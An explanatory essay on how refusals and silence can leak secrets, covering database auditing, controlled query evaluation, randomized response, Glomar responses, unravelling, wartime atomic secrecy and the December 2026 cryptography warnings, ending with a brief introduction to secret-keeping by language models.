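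The simplest rule withheld the sensitive places and released everything else. It withheld 24% of readings, and in 54% of those cases an app that knew the rule and the person's habits could still break the limit. The simulatable rule checks every place the person could be, given the readings released so far, without using their actual location. It withholds the reading if releasing any of those places would break the limit. On average, it released less than 13% fewer readings than the simplest rule, and it prevented all the breaches, assuming that the model of the person's movements was right.

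Götz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the current place and withholds some harmless readings at random. It withheld more on average, up to 31%, but it released more than the simulatable rule for 55% of the people. When the software predicted which rule would suit each person and used that one, it released 75.8% of all readings, compared with 76.4% for the simplest rule, which had no guarantee. These results are encouraging, but they come from people with fairly regular routines and only a few sensitive places. The simulatable rule does worst when a person could be in a sensitive place at any time, because it then has to withhold everything.

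Completely uninformative denials are safe, but the success of the random rule suggests that denials can sometimes reveal information and still be safe. Suppose that the auditor in the example of the sum of 15 denied the maximum whenever it was below 8 and answered otherwise. A denial would reveal that all three entries were below 8, but it wouldn't determine any of them, and neither would an answer of 8 or more. This auditor is safe for that query under the standard of full compromise, and it answers some queries that a simulatable auditor must deny. However, it would have to take what the denial revealed into account in every later decision.

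*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a scheme that accounts for what denials leak when queries ask for sums, maxima, minima, deviations or mixtures of these. It treats each decision as a series of optimisation problems. In principle, the scheme can answer some queries that a simulatable auditor would deny. But its safety depends on calculating the leak from every denial correctly, whereas a simulatable auditor's denials leak nothing.

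Simulatable auditors are also slow when there are many possible secrets, because they test each one. Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* that exact calculation is impractical for large problems, but an ordinary approximation may underestimate what the attacker knows. The auditor would then answer a question that it should have refused.

Mardziel and colleagues' method groups possible secrets into simple geometric regions and never underestimates the attacker's confidence. It handled the birthday questions in a few seconds, or in milliseconds with the simplest regions. But overestimates lead to unnecessary refusals. For a question about whether an object was within a certain distance of a target, the simplest regions fitted so badly that the estimate rose to 100%, so the agent would refuse under any lower limit. More flexible shapes gave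 the exact figure but took longer.

### Where does the guarantee stop?

Simulatability ensures that denials leak no information, but not that answers are safe. An auditor that denies every query is simulatable, and so is one that answers every query and reveals the whole database. Protection against harmful answers comes entirely from the definition of compromise that the auditor applies.

The attacker must also have the information that the auditor uses. In an example from Götz and colleagues, a user is equally likely to be at a shop or a clinic, and an attacker's probability for the clinic may rise by at most 25 percentage points. The simulatable rule withholds the reading in both places. An attacker who knows the user's habits learns nothing from this, and still gives the clinic a probability of 50%. Another attacker knows about the shop but thinks the other place is equally likely to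 be a clinic, a gym or a library, and so gives the clinic a probability of 17%. When the auditor withholds the reading, this attacker infers that the other place must be sensitive and is therefore the clinic. The probability rises to 50%, which breaks the limit. This attacker couldn't have simulated the auditor's decision, because it depended on habits the attacker didn't know.

Attackers who know more than the auditor expects are a more obvious danger. If a website already knows its user is under 26, a "yes" to the question about ages 24 to 30 leaves only two possible ages. Mardziel and colleagues suggest that an agent could guard against such mistakes by keeping a set of plausible beliefs and answering only if the answer would be safe under all of them. An example in the slides assumes that ages run from 30 to 60 and that no age is more than twice as likely as another. A wider set gives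 better protection but leads to more refusals.

Collusion causes the same problem, because two users together know more than the auditor assumes either one knows. If the auditor keeps a separate history for each user, one can get the maximum of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* while the other gets the maximum of *a*, *b* and *c*. If the answers are 90 and 80, the two users can work out that *d* is 90. Treating all users as one attacker prevents this, but then one person's questions limit the answers available to everyone else. Mardziel and colleagues point out that access controls have the same weakness, since a user who gives a birthday to one website and a birth year to another has no protection if the two sites share what they know.

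With a shared history, the auditor's decision depends on answers that other people received, so a user who sees only their own part of the session can't predict it. Such a denial can't reveal more about the data than those answers did, and the auditor has already checked that the answers are safe in combination. But a user who is denied on their first query, about a large group that the auditor would normally allow, can infer that someone else has been asking about the same people.

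## Can lying or randomness do better than refusing?

A simulatable auditor makes its refusals safe by refusing more often. Other database researchers have studied whether a system could lose fewer answers by sometimes giving a false one. Their field, controlled query evaluation, deals with yes-or-no questions and logical deduction, whereas auditing deals with sums and maxima. The owner lists the statements that a user must never be able to deduce, and a program called a censor checks each question before the system replies. The censor keeps a log of what the user knew at the start and has heard since. An answer counts as harmful if combining it with the log would imply a secret.

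In 1983, George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied refusal as a way to protect such secrets. *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 1995) allows the database to lie and gives an algorithm that lies only when it has to. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares 12 cases, which differ in the kind of secret, whether the user knows what is secret, and whether the censor refuses, lies or does both.

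### One applicant and two secrets

Suppose an employer can ask a health database yes-or-no questions about a job applicant, Ms Novak, who has cancer but not epilepsy. The employer must never learn that she has either illness, but may learn that she doesn't have one, since that wouldn't harm her. Biskup and Weibert use a similar example in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*.

The employer asks whether she has cancer. If the censor refused only when the true answer was "yes", a refusal would reveal that she has cancer, so it refuses whenever either possible answer would be harmful. It therefore also refuses to say whether she has epilepsy, although the true answer, "no", would be safe. Biskup and Bonatti published this rule in 2001, four years before Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed their simulatable auditor. The earlier rule also describes a simulatable auditor, though they did not use that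 term, because the decision to refuse never depends on her file.

A censor that lies would answer "no" to both questions, and the second "no" would be true. A problem arises if the employer first asks whether she has cancer *or* epilepsy. An honest "yes" doesn't reveal which, so a censor that protected only the two separate illnesses would give it. The employer then asks about cancer. A "yes" reveals one secret, and a "no" lets the employer deduce that she has epilepsy, which is false but also on the list. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert call cases like this, where every available answer is harmful, "hopeless situations" in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*. To avoid them, a lying censor must also protect the statement that at least one of the secrets is true, so it has to lie about "cancer or epilepsy" from the start.

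That extra secret can be impossible to keep. If the list covers every illness a hospital treats, the censor would have to hide that a patient there is ill, which everybody already knows. If the list includes both "she has cancer" and "she does not have cancer", no lie can hide that one of them is true.

Combining the two methods removes this problem. The censor in Biskup and Weibert (2005), *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, lies when the truth would be harmful and a false answer would not, and refuses only when every answer would be harmful. In that case it refuses whatever the truth is, so the refusal reveals nothing. It also no longer needs to protect "cancer or epilepsy". The table shows how each censor would reply about Ms Novak if the employer asked the same questions in two orders.

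| Session | Question | Truth | Refusing only | Lying only | Both methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Cancer or epilepsy? | Yes | Yes | No (a lie) | Yes |
| A | Cancer? | Yes | Refused | No (a lie) | Refused |
| A | Epilepsy? | No | Refused | No | Refused |
| B | Cancer? | Yes | Refused | No (a lie) | No (a lie) |
| B | Epilepsy? | No | Refused | No | No |
| B | Cancer or epilepsy? | Yes | Yes | No (a lie) | No (a lie) |

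For Ms Novak, each censor gives exactly one true answer per session, so the methods differ only in whether the other two replies are refusals or lies. An applicant with neither illness fares better with a censor that may lie, because all three answers are a true "no", whereas the refusing censor would withhold the separate answers about cancer and epilepsy in session B.

However, those honest answers are less useful than they seem. An employer who knows the policy knows that the lying censor answers "no" to the cancer question for everyone. By Bayes' theorem, a "no" given for everyone is no better as evidence than a refusal given for everyone. Lying therefore gives more useful answers only to the users it deceives, who take the answers at face value.

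The table also shows a weakness in policies that only protect each illness separately. In session A, the refusing censor confirms that Ms Novak has cancer or epilepsy, which may be enough for an employer looking for a reason to reject her. The owner can add that statement to the list, but the censor then refuses all three questions.

Lying loses its advantage with some other kinds of secret. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, considered policies that hide whether certain statements are true, when the user doesn't know which statements are covered. Refusal could then protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. If the user did know which statements were covered, simple lying would fail, because someone who knows that a system always lies about a statement can reverse the answer.

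In the combined method, the order of the questions determines which true answers the user gets. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids arbitrary choices between equally good censors by returning only the answers that all of them would give. It tests confidentiality by checking whether a database with secrets gives the same answers as one without. The method passes this test for yes-or-no questions that join facts with "and", but it isn't guaranteed to pass for questions that join them with "or".

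### What if the database may not know?

Many databases have gaps, so "I don't know" is a third possible answer, which lets a refusing censor answer more often. Biskup and Weibert's censor refuses the cancer question if the applicant's file records "yes" or is blank, and otherwise truthfully answers "no". The employer can't deduce from a refusal that the applicant has cancer, because the file could be blank. If the censor answered "I don't know" for blank files, a refusal would always mean "yes".

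The employer can still make a good guess. Suppose that 5% of files say "yes" to cancer, 1% are blank and the rest say "no". A refusal raises the probability of cancer from 5% to 83%. The censor still meets its definition of confidentiality, which requires only that another explanation remain possible, however unlikely. An auditor that prevents only full compromise has the same limitation.

*Censors for Boolean Description Logic* (Studer and Werner, 2014) proves that a truthful censor can't combine two desirable properties, minimal invasiveness and repudiation. A minimally invasive censor withholds an answer only when the truth would reveal a secret. A censor is repudiating if its replies are always consistent with a database in which none of the secrets hold. Suppose the secret is that Ms Novak has cancer, and a user asks whether she does. If her file records cancer, a truthful censor must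 refuse to answer. For that refusal to be deniable, the censor must also refuse for some file that doesn't record cancer. But the honest answer for that file would be harmless, so a minimally invasive censor would give it.

A lying censor can have both properties in Studer and Werner's setting, which allows a database to hold a general statement without the details. A file might record that Ms Novak has cancer or epilepsy without recording which. If the employer asks whether she has one or the other, the censor can honestly answer "yes", then falsely answer "I don't know" about each illness, and the employer can't deduce either. Because the censor can always lie safely by saying "I don't know", hopeless situations don't arise and it never has to refuse.

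Falsely claiming ignorance can do better than refusing, depending on whether the user finds the claim believable. In Studer and Werner's running example, a speed camera photographs a car shared by six people, and a policeman telephones their gardener to find out who was driving. The photograph shows a red-haired driver, and the gardener knows that only one of the six has red hair. The gardener could protect the driver by claiming not to know anyone's hair colour. Formally this works, because the policeman can't rule out that the claim is true, but he may well wonder how a gardener could fail to notice his employers' hair colour.

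### What does a lie cost?

A successful lie leaves users with a false belief that they may act on, whereas a refusal shows them that information is missing. Biskup and Weibert give this as the main advantage of refusal, since every answer a refusing system gives is true. They mention hospitals, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

Lies also spread when users can change the data. Suppose the database has a public rule that nobody with cancer may be listed as a blood donor, and the employer asks the system to list Ms Novak. Rejecting the request because it breaks the rule would reveal that she has cancer. In Biskup and colleagues' method for updates, the system reports that the change succeeded but leaves the database unchanged. If the employer later asks whether she is a donor, the system has to answer "yes" to stay consistent. This keeps her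 illness secret, but someone may now be relying on her to give blood when she isn't a donor.

If a secret gets out, a system that lied about it loses more trust than one that refused to answer. When the employer hears about Ms Novak's illness from someone else, an earlier refusal still looks like a policy, but an earlier "no" casts doubt on every other answer. Users who know exactly which statements the system lies about can discount only those, but other users have reason to doubt everything, including the true answers that lying was supposed to make possible.

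### Can chance protect an answer?

A system can also give random answers, which need not deceive anyone if it announces how it produces them. Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed the idea in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, where people may refuse to answer or lie. Each person uses a random device that the interviewer can't see, so no single answer shows for certain whether that person has the sensitive trait, but the interviewer can still estimate what proportion of the group has it.

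The encyclopedia entry *Randomized response* gives an example in which 100 people each secretly throw a die. Those who throw a 6 respond to the statement "I have consumed marijuana", and the others respond to "I have never consumed marijuana". Suppose 75 people say "yes". If π is the share who have consumed it, the expected share of "yes" answers is π/6 + 5(1 − π)/6. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives π = 12.5%.

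The answers still reveal something about individuals. A "yes" lowers the probability that a person has used marijuana from 12.5% to 2.8%, and a "no" raises it to 42%. The estimate also becomes less accurate. With direct and honest answers from 100 people, its standard error would be about 3.3 percentage points, but with the die it is 6.5. The survey would need almost four times as many people to be as accurate. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* shows how accuracy depends on the random device. The error shrinks as the device becomes more likely to select one particular statement, but each answer then reveals more.

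Repetition weakens the protection, as it does with random extra denials. If someone throws the die again each time and says "no" three times in a row, the probability rises to 95%. Using a random value that never changes prevents this. *Randomized response*, an article from the German bioethics centre DRZE, describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say "yes" whatever the truth was. Asking again would produce the same answer, because a birthday doesn't change. But using the same birthday for a different question would be a mistake, because anyone who answers "no" once has shown that the rule doesn't force them to say "yes", so any later "yes" is true.

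### Making the refusal itself random

Chance can also help decide whether to refuse. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits the factor by which changing one person's record can change the probability of any output. Propose-test-release, which Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced in 2009, applies this standard to refusals. The system proposes a limit on how much one record can affect the answer. It then calculates how many records would have to change before that limit failed, adds random noise to this number, and refuses if the result is too low. Otherwise, it releases the answer with enough noise to hide an effect as large as the limit.

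For a yes-or-no question, the proposed limit can be that no single record affects the answer, and the answer then needs no noise. Suppose someone asks whether more than 100 of 1,000 job applicants have cancer. If 40 do, 60 records could change without flipping the answer, so the system can safely answer "no". If 99 do, changing two records could flip the answer, so the system will almost certainly refuse.

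Suppose the designer allows probabilities to change by a factor of at most 2.72, with a one in a million chance of failure. The noise then usually changes the number by only one or two, and the system refuses if the noisy result is below about 13.8. An attacker knows that 86 of the other 999 applicants have cancer and thinks there is a 10% chance that Ms Novak does too. If she does, the total is 87 and the system refuses 78% of the time. If she doesn't, it is 86 and the system refuses 42% of the time. A refusal raises the attacker's estimate from 10% to 17%. Without the noise, the system would refuse only if the total was 87 or more, so a refusal would prove that she had cancer.

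This refusal depends on the data, unlike a simulatable auditor's, but the designer has limited how much it can reveal. However, the system usually refuses when the true total is close to the line, which may be when a researcher most needs the answer. Repeated questions are also dangerous, because each new test allows the odds to change by another factor of 2.72. Designers therefore set a total budget and refuse everything once it runs out. These refusals reveal nothing about the data, because they depend only on how many questions the user has asked.

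### Hiding a whistleblower's report

The same reasoning applies when visible choices depend on confidential information. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to investigate. The organisations see the audits but not the reports. If an audit begins soon after an employee learns of wrongdoing, and few others knew about it, the employer may guess who reported it. Richter and Kusner consider this especially important for AI companies, because employees and contractors may notice many risks before any regulator can.

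They assume that the organisation knows the auditor's method, sees every choice of target, and knows about all the reports except one, whose existence it is trying to establish. The auditor must choose targets so that this one report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Richter and Kusner proved that seeing the audits then raises the organisation's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2, whatever it believed beforehand. If δ is 0.1, an organisation that starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly can reach at most 55%. The guarantee covers one report at a time, so the limit could rise to 70% for someone who files four.

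The auditor could adapt randomised response by sometimes picking a target at random and otherwise picking the organisation with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that this can't beat purely random auditing by more than δ. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, the auditor would pick the most-reported one at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A single report can put an organisation in the lead, so the auditor must follow the reports rarely enough to hide that one report, and this method follows them just as rarely when an organisation leads by a hundred.

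Adding noise to the counts works much better. The auditor adds random noise to each organisation's number of reports, investigates the organisation with the highest noisy count, and then resets its count. The noise may hide a narrow lead but not a wide one. With the same δ and a single choice among ten organisations, Richter and Kusner's formula implies that the auditor would pick an organisation with a 20-report lead more than 99.8% of the time. The noise needed grows very slowly with the number of audits, in proportion to the square root of its logarithm. In simulations of repeated audits, the method performed nearly as well as an auditor who always followed the true counts.

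Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, and their guarantee depends on the auditor keeping the reports confidential. It also covers only the choice of which company to audit. An auditor who chooses a company by this method but then asks only about the project an employee complained about could still expose the employee.

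## Why do governments neither confirm nor deny?

In Richter and Kusner's model, a company tries to find out whether one confidential report exists. Governments also receive requests that could reveal whether a file exists, which can be as sensitive as its contents. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. An agency that refuses in the ordinary way admits that it has something to withhold. In a Glomar response, the agency instead declines to say whether it has any such records.

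### The ship and the one-bit secret

The term "Glomar response" comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in the early 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific. The National Archives' *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer* points out that the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" predates this mission. Public listings described the ship as a research vessel owned by the Summa Corporation. In March 1975 several news organisations reported that its real owner was the US government, and later stories described the CIA's attempts to persuade editors not to publish.

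Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, asked for the CIA's records of those attempts. She asked only about conversations with editors, but a "yes" would have shown that the CIA had an interest in the ship. The agency therefore refused to say whether it had any records, because it said their existence or non-existence was itself classified. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington compared her request to one for a document that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No", which means the protected data was a single bit.

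Popular accounts of the CIA's reply are wittier than the wording the judges quoted in 1976. The Office of Government Information Services (2024), the federal FOIA ombudsman, quotes the reply as adding that "hypothetically, if such information were to exist", it would be classified. The 1976 wording is also hypothetical and refers to "any records that might exist".

Although the story had already been in the newspapers, the ombudsman explains that the government refused to confirm it because a leak is not an official acknowledgement, whereas confirming the records would have been one. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, argued in an affidavit for a related case that naming the agencies involved would disclose the programme's purpose and could severely damage foreign relations. A foreign government can ignore a newspaper story but may have to respond to an admission,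 so confirming a secret can do great harm even when most readers already believe it.

Refusing to comment also had a drawback, because the refusal itself could be reported. Unredacted (2012), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, describes how CIA director William Colby persuaded the administration not to comment. The next day, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA".

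### What do the courts require?

In 1976 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. Some accounts, including Unredacted's, wrongly report that it upheld the CIA's position. Phillippi accepted that the government may sometimes refuse to reveal whether records exist, but she objected that the trial judge had decided the case on two sealed affidavits that she couldn't read or answer.

The appeals judges agreed with her and set out a procedure. The agency must first file a public affidavit that explains, in as much detail as possible, why it can neither confirm nor deny. The requester can then challenge that explanation and seek further evidence. The judge may read secret material in private only after that, because a judge reading alone has no help from anyone who wants the records released. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that a statute already exempted the CIA and that the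 majority would force it to disclose secrets in order to protect them.

His worry has some basis, because if the CIA could write a persuasive public explanation only when it had records, the explanation would reveal that they exist. A safe affidavit has to argue from the subject of the request, in words the agency could have used even if it had no records. This applies the test for a simulatable auditor to the reasons for a refusal as well as to the decision.

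The D.C. Circuit's second decision in *Phillippi v. CIA*, in 1981, records that the new Carter administration abandoned the Glomar response and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977. The government had already disclosed, in a tax case in Los Angeles, that it owned the ship. After the acknowledgment, the dispute turned to the contents of the records, and the CIA won on that issue.

An agency can't keep refusing to confirm a fact it has officially acknowledged. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled against the CIA, which had refused to confirm or deny that it had documents about drone strikes. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the CIA lost because it had itself acknowledged having them. EPIC had lost its own case against the National Security Agency (NSA) the year before, because its evidence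 of a partnership between the NSA and Google came from news reports. Even a president's words may not be enough. FOIA Wiki describes a ruling that Donald Trump's tweets did not confirm the existence of documents about an investigation into him, because he was reacting to the press. The court held that acknowledgement can't rest on "public speculation, no matter how widespread".

Without that limit, a journalist could expose any secret by publishing a guess and demanding a reply. But it also lets an agency refuse to confirm something that hardly anyone doubts.

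### Why do people assume the worst?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but can't lie about it. They found that buyers should assume that a seller who stays silent has goods of the lowest quality.

Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Each seller has an inspection report and may show it or keep quiet. Buyers can't tell the silent sellers apart, so they offer each of them the average value of the silent sellers' cars.

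| Sellers still silent | What buyers offer them | Who gains by showing the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | $6,000 | The $8,000 and $10,000 sellers |
| $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 | $4,000 | The $6,000 seller |
| $2,000 and $4,000 | $3,000 | The $4,000 seller |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Each seller who reveals their car's quality makes buyers think worse of the cars whose owners stay silent, until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by speaking.

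The result depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a report. Suppose instead that sellers are equally likely to have any of the five cars, but half of them never had an inspection and so can't prove anything. Sellers with reports on $2,000 and $4,000 cars can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without reports. Buyers would offer a silent seller about $5,143, so a seller with a report on a $6,000 car would still show it. Silence no longer identifies the bad cars, because sellers who have better cars but no report are silent too.

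An agency with no records can clear up suspicion by saying so, but each time it does, its refusals on other requests reveal more. A refusal reveals nothing about whether records exist only if it is equally likely whether or not they do. An agency that protects every sensitive file always refuses when records exist, so to reveal nothing, it must also refuse every time they don't. If it refuses in only a share *b* of the cases where there are no records, a refusal raises the probability that records exist from *p* to *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

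If *p* is 10% and the agency refuses in only half of the cases where it has no records, a refusal raises the probability to 18%. If it refuses in a tenth of them, a refusal raises the probability to 53%. To keep the probability at or below 20%, the agency would have to refuse in at least four out of nine such cases. Even then, the same subject might come up in several requests, and the small increases would add up.

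For decades, the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, even if the ship carried none. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided to bar nuclear-armed vessels, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the Americans would not say whether it carried them. The Navy could have kept the visit by making an exception for a ship without nuclear weapons, but New Zealand would then have had good reason to treat the next refusal as an admission.

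No agency applies the strict rule to everything. The CIA, for example, would gain little by refusing to confirm that it has records about its canteen. A Glomar response therefore still shows that officials consider the subject sensitive. Classification guides, which list in advance what officials should treat as secret, help them decide when to respond this way.

### Can anyone check the refusal?

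Uniform refusal leaves many people without an answer even though their requests may involve no secret. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *D.C. appeals court upholds CIA Glomar response* describes a man who wanted to know why the United States had barred his grandfather, Sveinn Valfells, from entering the country. The court allowed the CIA to neither confirm nor deny that it had records, so the family had no way to tell whether any existed.

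Civil liberties lawyers object that agencies can abuse Glomar responses. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, such a response "completely defeats a FOIA request", because the agency never has to explain why the contents of any document are exempt. The group believes that this tempts agencies that want to keep secrets, and that the CIA has been using the response more and more. The problem is inherent in the method, because a refusal that conceals whether records exist also conceals whether the agency is protecting a spy or hiding an embarrassment.

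The courts reply that a judge can be told things that may have to be kept from the public. Under the 1976 ruling, a judge who finds the refusal unjustified can make the agency say whether it has records, list any it has, and justify withholding each one. This is a real check, but a weaker one than in an ordinary FOIA case, where the judge can read the disputed documents. The government writes the affidavits explaining its refusal, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that a judge in a Glomar case has nothing else to examine.

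### Did secrecy give the atomic bomb away?

Information can also leak when people stop publishing. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940, searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Atomic Heritage Foundation also says that he wrote to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1942.

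Flyorov's reasoning was good. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and a field that active doesn't stop publishing by chance. Some of them might have moved to other war work, such as radar, but that would not easily explain why all the leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their results. They could have hidden this better by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission, just as an agency has to refuse even when it has no records, so that its refusals don't reveal that records exist.

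The usual story is less reliable on the details and on what the letter achieved. In the library's version, Flyorov reads *Physical Review Letters*, which wasn't founded until 1958. That version also exaggerates the silence in Germany, where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann kept publishing about the products of fission. More importantly, Flyorov worked out the secret from the silence, but Moscow probably didn't need him to, because it had another source. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American work shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and that these reports made the leadership more interested in its own nuclear scientists.

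Two years later, the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made with uranium-235. Army counterintelligence agents investigated Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, who explained that the science came from published sources. The historian Albert Berger described the investigation in 1984, using the wartime files. In the best-known anecdote about it, Campbell persuades the agents not to ban atomic fiction because readers would notice its sudden disappearance. That anecdote comes mainly from Campbell himself, so it is less well established than the investigation.

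Wartime censors already knew about the problem Campbell described. In June 1943 they had asked editors to avoid mentioning atomic energy and a list of chemical elements. The list included uranium, but also elements with no obvious use in a bomb, such as ytterbium and rhenium, so editors could not be sure which one mattered.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government drew attention to a secret by trying to suppress it. Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. In March the government obtained an injunction to stop it. Officials had to tell the court that the article contained secret nuclear data, so anyone following the case learned that Morland's design was at least partly right, since the government would have had no reason to sue over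 a completely wrong one. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. The court record doesn't show whether the article helped any country build a weapon.

If officials had ignored the article, readers would have had one more unconfirmed theory about the bomb. But ignoring it would have protected the secret only if officials ignored accurate and inaccurate articles alike. The US Department of Energy now tells its staff not to comment on classified information that appears in public.

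### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Its reason was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the affected cryptographic systems.

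Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a little more the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery was new and valid. He said it was separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published that week, but declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) added that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately, that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, and that they did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

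The agencies confirmed that a secret existed, so this was not a Glomar response. They could hardly have asked for an expensive change without giving a reason. The new standards replace public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on keys and check signatures, so an outsider could also infer that the weakness was probably there.

It was harder to tell which public-key method had the weakness, and two specialists disagreed about how to read the NSA's technical advice. The agency had told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, including most elliptic curves, which are commonly used for keys and signatures. It still allowed a larger curve called P-384, and an older method called RSA with large keys, as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, used across the internet, were probably broken or much weaker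 than people had thought.

Hurst (2026) replied in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so one would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of the flagged methods had been approved for national security systems.

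Bayes' theorem shows how much each side could claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider starts with four equally likely explanations. Suppose also that the NSA would be 90% likely to repeat its old advice if the attack broke neither stopgap, but only 30% likely if it broke one of them, because the agency would not want to rely on a broken method.

| What the attack affects | Probability before | Chance of the same advice | Probability after |
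| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only 256-bit elliptic curves | 25% | 90% | 37.5% |
| Elliptic curves of every size | 25% | 30% | 12.5% |
| RSA | 25% | 30% | 12.5% |
| An older method outside the approved lists | 25% | 90% | 37.5% |

The probability that 256-bit curves are affected is the total of the first two rows, which is 50% before and after. On these numbers, Hurst is right that the advice adds nothing to the case against those curves. But the probability for RSA has halved, so the advice reveals something about the stopgaps.

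Changes from the old guidance were more informative than the parts that repeated it. Valsorda noticed that the NSA now permitted a widely available combination of old and new methods, contrary to its earlier recommendations, and took this as a sign of urgency. A cryptography researcher interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called the warning itself "quite rare".

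Some outsiders relied on tips instead. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Such tips could be better evidence than the NSA's list, but outsiders could not check them.

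Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the secret, gave another clue when they moved up the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. That suggests they didn't expect a cheap attack within days, although they may have been unable to move faster.

By 6 December no official had named an affected standard or explained how serious the weakness was. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that arose without these details, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned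 one and could take important systems down.

Naming the method would have calmed some of these fears, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. By confirming that the weaknesses existed, the agencies had already shown rival laboratories that a search could succeed and that two companies had managed it separately.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses and kept them secret so that it could exploit them. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA normally says nothing about its codebreaking, so its silence on this question ought to reveal very little. But in 2014 it denied a Bloomberg report that it had known for years about Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used encryption software. If the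 agency denies such reports when it has nothing to hide, people have more reason to be suspicious when it refuses to comment.

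## Do language models reveal secrets when they refuse to share them?

Officials use classification guides to decide when to refuse, but a language model that holds a secret usually has only a few sentences of instruction to keep it private. The secret might be a discount code in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or a health record that an AI assistant can see while it writes an email to someone else. Both are part of the model's context, all the text it processes before replying, and anything in the context can affect any word of the reply. Nobody writes down the refusal policy that results, so researchers have to work it out by experiment.

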